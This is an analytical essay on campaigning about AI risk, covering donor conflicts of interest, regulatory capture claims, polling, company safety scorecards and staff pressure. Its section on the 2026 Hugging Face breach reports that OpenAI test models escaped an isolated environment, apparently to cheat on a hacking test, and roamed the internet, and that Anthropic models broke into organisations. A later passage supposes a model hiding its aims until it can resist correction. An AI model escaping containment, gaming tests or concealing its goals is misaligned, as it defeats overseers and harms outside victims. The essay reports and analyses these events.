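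Effective altruists still disagree about the grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave the funder some influence over safety.

### Do donors' interests bias the message?

In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that stories of AI doom raise the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, and that those shares help pay for METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the allegation. It cited Forbes estimates that the shares were worth $500 million in November 2025 and could amount to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, or over $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares were all in his foundation and that he did not benefit from them personally. Tuna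 had earlier said that they moved the shares in part to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

The transfer removed the couple's personal profit, but part of the conflict of interest remains because their philanthropy will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers. Bass's theory also depends on warnings making Anthropic more valuable. Warnings may do so by advertising how powerful its product is, but they also encourage governments to restrict that product, and a ban on superintelligence would presumably greatly reduce the value of its shares.

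Any bias from the shares is more likely to make the demands milder. Andrea Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, complained in 2023 that close ties to AI companies had made some effective altruists subservient to them. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's forum, argues that this can happen without a conspiracy, because donors who work at Anthropic will tend to support research that is compatible with the company's survival, and groups that want the company to stop will get little funding. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason.

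The large grants that Coefficient publicises go to research, including more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, and $68 million for Epoch AI. But a funder may turn down PauseAI because it doubts that protests work, and an outsider can't easily tell whether that is the reason.

Some donors and grantees have acted against the interests of companies they had ties to. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, although he has invested in Anthropic. He also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy before its lobbying arm backed California's testing bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes that would have weakened it, then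 later concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

These cases rule out the simple charge that donors dictate what grantees say. Donors could still shape the field by choosing whom to fund, so that it has some bold groups but far fewer than it would with different donors.

Other accusations rest mostly on personal connections. In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the government to slow automated AI development. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, traced the careers and donations of the people who helped organise the letter to effective altruist groups. The article showed that the organisers belonged to one network, but not that the signatories were insincere. It also wrongly described Tallinn, one of the Future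 of Life Institute's five directors, as its leader.

### Do the warnings help large companies shut out rivals?

In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to bring about rules that would hurt open-source competitors. LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar charge. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning control over the rules meant to restrain it. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he also calls groups tied to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

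The suspicion had some basis. Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Two months later, staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined think-tank researchers in writing *Frontier AI Regulation*, which also discussed licensing. A licence costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, and the leading companies would probably help write the tests for obtaining one.

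AI companies have been less enthusiastic about actual bills. A 2024 California bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted most start-ups, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Their opposition is hard to explain if they wanted regulation to exclude smaller rivals. A cost threshold does not fully protect those rivals, however, because a newcomer has to cross it to compete at the frontier.

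In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi also argues that AI companies are not using fears of extinction as marketing, because they discourage their own staff from talking publicly about it and some of the most worried have resigned in order to speak. This is good evidence that the employees are sincere, but a company could still want to control the message and choose which warnings to publicise.

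Advocates' sincerity doesn't settle these disputes, because a company can profit from a rule that campaigners want for honest reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers for profit. American chemical producers had commercial reasons to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their support did not make the ban worse.

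It is more useful to ask who would gain from each proposal. Anthropic's policy programme includes tighter export controls on advanced chips and measures against "distillation attacks", in which companies train models on the outputs of a rival's model. These measures could make the world safer, but they would also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Coordinated pacing might likewise preserve the leading companies' advantage. Incident reporting would protect them much less, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would prohibit what several of them are trying to build.

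### Whom do the advocates represent?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement, criticised its intellectual roots in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping schools of thought, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres traced these schools partly to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the same ideas inspire both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the campaign to make it safe. They also argued that talk of saving humanity lets powerful people avoid responsibility for the harm their systems already do to marginalised groups.

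In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these reinforce one another: career advisers direct newcomers to problems the community already considers important, and prizes reward work on them. Campos and Schiff repeat a similar criticism, that the field is a "near-monoculture", and contrast this elite-led project with mass movements such as environmentalism.

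A 2024 survey of effective altruists supports the description. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that respondents were 68.8 per cent male and 75 per cent white, with an average age of 32.4. About 70 per cent leaned left, so conservatives make a similar charge. In a memo obtained by Curi and Caputo (2026) for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, a Trump adviser accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and foreigners over citizens.

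A claim about AI is no less likely to be true because young, educated men make it. The concern's origins in longtermism prove little either, since people who reject the rest of longtermism can still fear a machine they can't control. The stronger objection is about priorities. A 2023 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber pointed out that AI errors had already led to people losing state benefits and refugees losing their asylum claims, but that these harms hardly concerned the organisers of the Bletchley Park summit. The post also described the feared catastrophe as hundreds of years away, whereas many safety advocates expect it within decades or sooner.

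The wider public shares much of the worry. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The campaign's 2026 coalition has also brought in unions and churches. But donors and staff still decide most of what campaigners ask for, and someone who lost benefits to a faulty program has little influence over those decisions.

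### Government money and disclosure

The landmine campaign took money from governments. Some of them, including Norway and Canada, also helped pay for the Landmine Monitor, which judges its own funders' compliance with the treaty. The funding did the campaign little visible harm, probably because these governments openly wanted a ban and stood to make no money from it. Human Rights Watch refuses government money, and the Future of Life Institute accepts none from governments or AI companies. For an American group that lobbies on a technology central to rivalry with China, foreign government money would probably be more damaging than Norwegian money was to the landmine campaign.

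Funding seems to damage authority most when the funder gains from a particular answer. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less if a drug company had funded it than if the government had, even when the methods were equally rigorous. Disclosure lowered trust in both sound and poor research, so an honest group may lose trust by being open about its funding.

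Disclosing a conflict of interest can also fail to protect the audience. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing did not correct for it enough.

Irreplaceable, a campaign launched in August 2026 to organise student walkouts over AI, offers organisers $2,000 a week but names no donors on its public pages, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. One of Irreplaceable's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. Critics call the campaign astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign posing as a popular one. Publishing a list of donors would address the suspicion that it has hidden backers and help people judge whether the critics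 are right.

Groups that evaluate AI companies need stricter rules than campaigners do, because the companies rely on their verdicts. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies, while METR refuses it from both the companies and their executives. METR told Transformer that it had turned down donations to stay impartial. It does use free access to the companies' models, and could hardly test them otherwise.

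## Why catastrophes that have not happened are hard to campaign on

Some harms are much easier to campaign on than others, regardless of funding. Keck and Sikkink found that activist networks succeeded most often on issues of legal equality of opportunity and on issues of bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short causal chain linked the harm to someone responsible. Landmines closely fit the second kind, since a surgeon could point to a child's missing leg and name the armies that had laid mines nearby. Bob (2009), in *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise*, drew on their work and added that the culprit in most successful human rights cases is a state.

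A warning that AI may one day escape human control is hard to campaign on because nobody can yet point to a victim, and the chain of events from a training run to a disaster has many disputed steps.

### Who decides which harms get attention

The political scientist Charli Carpenter doubted that an issue's attributes alone explain its success. In *Setting the Advocacy Agenda* (2007), she examined children born of wartime rape in Bosnia. They were identifiable, vulnerable and at risk of abandonment and abuse, yet the main children's rights organisations did not campaign for them. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she drew on focus groups with people who worked on protecting civilians, and found that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which issues the rest take up. These organisations consider an issue's merits, but also whether it suits their mandate, who is promoting it and how it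 would affect their partners.

Bob calls such organisations gatekeepers, and names Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. He uses the Dalits, formerly called Untouchables, as an example of what gatekeepers can overlook. Dalits number about 160 million in India and 90 million elsewhere, yet international human rights groups long neglected them despite the scale of the abuse.

Carpenter also studied autonomous weapons, which had hardly injured anyone when the campaign against them began. A few academics founded a committee for robot arms control in 2009 but attracted little support from established groups. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and an international campaign started in 2013. Support from a gatekeeper such as Human Rights Watch can therefore make up for a lack of victims. Established human rights groups have done far less about superintelligence, so its opponents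 have had to build their own organisations and recruit unions and churches one at a time.

### Four AI harms compared

| Harm | Identifiable victims | Bodily harm | Chain to someone responsible | Main organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Many, mostly women and girls | Seldom direct | Short: the maker, then the app | Women's and children's groups |
| Autonomous weapons | Few confirmed cases | Death and injury | Disputed among commander, programmer and manufacturer | Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross |
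| AI-assisted biological attack | None known | Mass illness and death | Clear for the attacker, long for the AI developer | Biosecurity and AI nonprofits |
| Loss of human control | None | Possibly everyone's death | Long, and perhaps nobody intended it | AI safety nonprofits |

Sexual deepfakes are the easiest AI harm to campaign on, although they rarely injure anyone physically. Elliston Berry, a Texan, was 14 when a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her, and she later campaigned for a federal law. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act 409 to 2 in April 2025. It makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. President Trump signed it, though he has opposed most other regulation of AI.

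Campaigners can usually show the harm that autonomous weapons do, but they can seldom tell from the wreckage whether a person or a machine chose the target. In a biological attack, the attacker would be the obvious culprit, and a developer whose model had helped could reply that the same information was in a library. Loss of control is the weakest case for campaigners on every criterion except severity, which Keck and Sikkink's theory gives little weight.

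### Warnings without witnesses

Victims' stories are often thought to be powerful because people care more about one person than about a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave participants $5 and let them donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics gave $1.14. But Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference. An earlier meta-analysis had found only a very small effect. Testimony probably helps campaigns by giving reporters a story and legislators facts they can check.

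Because the catastrophe they warn about has not happened, opponents of superintelligence have to argue from probabilities. AI researchers disagree widely about these, so a legislator who does not want to act can easily find a reputable expert who agrees.

If limits on AI prevented a catastrophe, that success would also be hard to see. Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county-level votes in American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might misread the new year's date. Little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had never been real. Some countries that had done much less also had few failures,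 so the sceptics may have been partly right. A government that prohibited superintelligence could face the same doubt indefinitely.

Campaigners also have to decide whether to give a date. Without one, politicians can always put off acting until after the next election, but a date that passes uneventfully damages the campaigners' credibility. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals still employ them. In the autumn of 2026 he warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. If Congress does nothing and no disaster follows by the end of 2027, opponents will surely quote him. The warning could still be correct, because he was talking about when control becomes impossible to secure, which might be well before anyone gets hurt.

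### Where precaution prevailed

Governments have sometimes acted before any harm occurred, as they did with blinding lasers. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any state had put them there. The United States and the Soviet Union already had missiles on the ground, which were cheaper and easier to control than orbital weapons, and each could watch the other's launches. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, the Council of Europe took less than a year to agree on a ban on cloning people. Many people found the idea repugnant, and no industry depended on it.

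Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a harder case because companies were already selling them. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases, then common in spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Campaigners could connect the danger to skin cancer, a disease people already feared. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were cheap substitutes. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was more difficult, and governments agreed to limit production worldwide only in 1987, after scientists had found the hole.

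In all these cases, governments asked for a small sacrifice. Superintelligence is different because several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, and nothing else would give them what they hope to gain from it. Some narrower limits on AI look more like the successful precedents. One is a ban on AI in nuclear decisions, which few officials want to give up. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that more than 200 participants at an assembly of Nobel laureates endorsed a declaration calling for such a ban.

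### What warnings do to public opinion

Critics often say that warnings about existential risk distract people from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate effects on society or AI's benefits, and then said how much various dangers worried them. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

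The experiments rebut the charge as it applies to public concern. But they measured reactions soon after people read a few headlines, and the critics also object to how ministers, journalists and donors spend their time and money.

Frightening messages can also change what people do. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined studies of fear-based messages covering 27,372 people and found a fairly small average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. Most of the studies were about health, where someone can stop smoking or book a test. AI is harder for an individual to act on, as Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told an Associated Press reporter: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

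In a September poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, but people worried much more about other people using AI to do harm. Answers depend a great deal on how the question is worded. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which asked about the level of risk, only 33 per cent said there was a high risk of human extinction. In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and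 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

Few of these worried people put AI first. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2 per cent of voters called AI the country's biggest issue, against 29 per cent for the cost of living. In an October poll that let people name several issues that mattered most to their vote, 35 per cent named AI and 85 per cent named the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Someone can sincerely fear extinction and still vote on the price of food, so a politician who ignores the fear may lose very few votes.

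The public also wants milder limits than many campaigners do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In 2026 campaigners gained a real incident to point to. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI admitted that the attacker was its own models. The company had removed their guardrails to test their hacking skills and confined them to a supposedly isolated environment. According to the Center for AI Safety, they broke out, apparently to cheat on the test, and were on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, in some cases as early as April.

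Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the breach a "warning shot". The breach had some of the attributes Keck and Sikkink described. People could name the companies responsible, and the models had done something nobody told them to do. But the victims were mostly other companies, and nobody was physically hurt.

Opinion about the pace of AI hardly moved. In a survey published in June, before the breach, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 64 per cent in September. The surveys may have worded the question differently, which could hide a small change. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 1 per cent of voters called AI the biggest issue and 4 per cent ranked it first or second. A month later, Puck's poll also found 4 per cent ranking it first or second, though some voters may have answered before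 they heard of the breach.

By the midterm elections on 3 November, AI had become more important in politics than these figures suggest. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in April only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. However, voters in the exit poll could call several issues major factors, and the poll grouped AI with data centres.

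Data centres may explain much of that 56 per cent. Two days after Hugging Face's announcement, people in 42 states held 142 protests against data centres. Organisers must have planned these before the breach became public. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities, including most Republicans, oppose having one nearby. A data centre has neighbours who can complain about their electricity bills and a named company to blame, much as the theory of issue attributes would predict. Local voters can also block a building, but they have no direct way to stop a training run.

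No new federal law on AI safety had followed the breach by the end of November. By early August, members of both parties had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Such bills usually take more than a few weeks to draft, so the breach probably drew attention to them more than it caused them. In September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the elections.

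The elections improved the prospects for AI legislation more than the breach had. Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a new cross-party House caucus that plans to assess AI incidents as they happen. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. House Democrats had also asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, 2026), though the request has no legal force. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

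The breach can't explain much of the Democrats' victory. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

Companies responded faster than Congress, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training or testing. They had been embarrassed in public, and because they control their own laboratories, they did not need anyone else's agreement to pause. In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to leave its "default path" towards superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to.

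### The argument for relying on accidents

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have argued that safety work could make a catastrophe more likely. They reason that humanity may need a lasting ban on research into dangerous AI to survive, and that people will probably not support one until they have seen AI do serious harm. Safety work makes accidents rarer and milder, so it may prevent the events that would have persuaded people. On this argument, it might be better to allow accidents and use each one to argue for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred set out and criticise this reasoning in *Automation and Its Discontents*.

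Sterri and Skjelbred object on ethical grounds that this would expose people to serious harm, without their consent, for a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. Working for a ban after an accident that campaigners tried to prevent does not raise the same problem.

They also doubt that the strategy would work. People who profit from AI can describe a small accident as a fixable fault, as LeCun did with the incidents of 2026, and after a very large one it may be too late to respond. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, giving no warning. The Hugging Face breach makes this less likely as a general rule, because it showed that some models misbehave early, but a more capable model could still hide its aims.

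Sterri and Skjelbred propose campaigning on job losses instead. Rapid automation would give unions in many countries a reason to demand a ban, and employers would find mass unemployment harder to dismiss as a glitch. Workers are also identifiable victims who can speak for themselves. But Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy shares some of the faults they criticise. They suggest that campaigners may at first have to oppose measures that reduce the harm to workers, and they admit that unemployment could strengthen authoritarian movements. They also concede that workers would hardly trust campaigners who had helped to speed up automation, so the plan could fail if it became public.

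The history of drug regulation suggests that campaigners need not choose between preventing accidents and learning from them. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, which spared most American families. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, but opponents had weakened it. After the story reached American newspapers in July 1962, Kelsey's refusal became one of the best arguments for the bill, which Congress strengthened and passed unanimously within three months.

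## Campaigns to change the conduct of AI companies

Campaigners take many of their demands straight to AI developers because a company can stop its own training run within hours, while a law forcing it to stop may take years to pass. Only about a dozen companies matter, and most of them want to be seen as responsible. Activists in London can also embarrass a company in California, even though they cannot vote in American elections.

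Such campaigns usually depend on a promise the company has already made. Keck and Sikkink called the method "accountability politics", in which activists point out the gap between what an actor has publicly endorsed and what it does. Campaigners obtain a pledge, turn it into a standard that outsiders can measure, and grade companies against it. They then publicise any shortfall and try to put pressure on the companies through staff, customers, investors or lawmakers.

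### The Seoul commitments and Google DeepMind

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks.

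The safety commitments that 16 AI firms made at the 2024 Seoul summit were voluntary. Each company chose its own thresholds, and there was no deadline for publishing the results of safety tests. At Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024.

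Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google described the release as experimental. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the card was still missing and that Google had not said whether AISI had tested the model. Google published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month.

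PauseAI treated this as a broken promise. In June its supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, and its members emailed their MPs. On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from several parties accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments in an open letter to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. TIME first reported the letter and named a former defence secretary, Des Browne, among the signatories. Google told the magazine that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it.

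The case against Google was good but not conclusive. The commitments set no deadline, so Google could argue that publishing a model card late still met them. They also did not require companies to let governments test their models. Google's silence about who had tested the model was harder to defend, because it had promised to explain this. In its letter, PauseAI UK (2025) tried to close these loopholes by asking Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say for each release which outside bodies had tested the model and when.

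Google published a model card when it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, and said it had given AISI early access. The letter may have helped, but Google had other reasons to be more careful. It had signed the EU's code of practice over the summer, and California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety information about new models.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since 2024. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

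Scores run from 0 to 4.3 (an A+). The earlier scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling much more capable systems.

| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
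| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the seven companies in both editions improved, but none by more than 0.26 points. The institute changed some indicators between editions, so gains this small may not mean much, but xAI's fall is too large to dismiss for that reason.

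Research on other industries gives some reason to expect grades to work. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred American companies after a rating agency began to grade their environmental records. Those with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did, especially where improvements cost little. Holding back a model costs an AI company more than publishing a document, so scorecards are more likely to get a company to publish a whistleblowing policy than to delay a release.

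Another difficulty is that the index's publisher wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Two of the reviewers, Stuart Russell and Encode founder Sneha Revanur, also campaign for limits on AI. In 2024 Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. The institute now says it wants to create "reputational pressure". A company could reasonably object to being graded by a campaign group, although most of the evidence behind the grades is public.

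SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses only how companies identify, measure and manage risk, ranked the companies differently. In July 2025, at the same time as the institute's summer edition, it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The institute had put Meta last of the five. Both organisations put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top but considered even their practices inadequate, and these shared conclusions are more reliable than the exact ranking.

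Neither scorecard directly measures whether companies keep their promises. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani tried to measure this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight promises companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards into specific criteria, then looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average score on that promise was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

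A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero. The study measured disclosure, so some companies may have behaved better than their scores suggest. But outsiders cannot credit precautions that a company keeps secret. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should have to show, in a form others can verify, how they are meeting each promise.

### Pressure from staff

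Employees can put pressure on AI companies because they know what happens inside them and are hard to replace. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google responded by letting the contract lapse and promising not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military work, according to the Future of Life Institute.

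In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing an agreement never to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the agreements. The next month, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to give up such agreements, provide an anonymous way to report dangers to the board and to regulators, and not retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

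The signatories asked for procedures that make other campaigns possible, because campaigners must learn of a broken promise before they can publicise it. They had some success. OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026 had a much larger aim, slowing automated AI development. The signatories addressed the government, perhaps because a slowdown at one company would only help its rivals. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the letter's name for an essay and linked to the letter's website.

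Employees don't always press for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, which he did within five days. Many of these employees expected to sell shares in a deal that depended on the company's survival. Employees at other leading companies also own stock, which may make them reluctant to support limits that would reduce its value.

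### Protesters and customers

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that lasted about 30 days. He wanted the company to stop racing towards more capable AI. Michaël Trazzi fasted for about a week outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He asked only that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other companies agreed to do the same. Neither company met the demands.

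The following January, an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. He answered, "I think so." This was close to what Trazzi had wanted, though there is no evidence that the hunger strike caused it. The statement committed Hassabis to little, because he would have to pause only if all his competitors did.

Protests against companies tend to work when they attract attention and the company is already vulnerable. Brayden King (2008) found that boycotts of American companies won concessions more often when the press covered them and when the company's reputation had been declining. Customers can reduce a company's sales in a way that a handful of people outside an office cannot, and some tried to do so in early 2026.

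The US defence department was using Anthropic's models on classified networks, under a contract worth up to $200 million, and demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that fire without human involvement. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure normally meant for foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

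Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. The research company Sensor Tower estimated that removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295 per cent in a day, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. Customers could act quickly because they had a similar product to switch to and a simple story about which company had behaved better. They would find it harder to punish a company for training a model too early, since all its main competitors train models too.

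Anthropic acted as a norm entrepreneur in this dispute and suffered for it, which makes its sincerity easier to believe. Its position was narrower than that of Stop Killer Robots. Amodei said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, not that such weapons were always wrong. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index still criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

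### Amodei's essays and the embedded evaluators

Amodei has long argued that a leading company can improve the rest of the industry by example, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described one way this works. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Like the petition at Google, this tactic uses a company's need for skilled staff to influence its conduct, but the pressure comes from a competitor.

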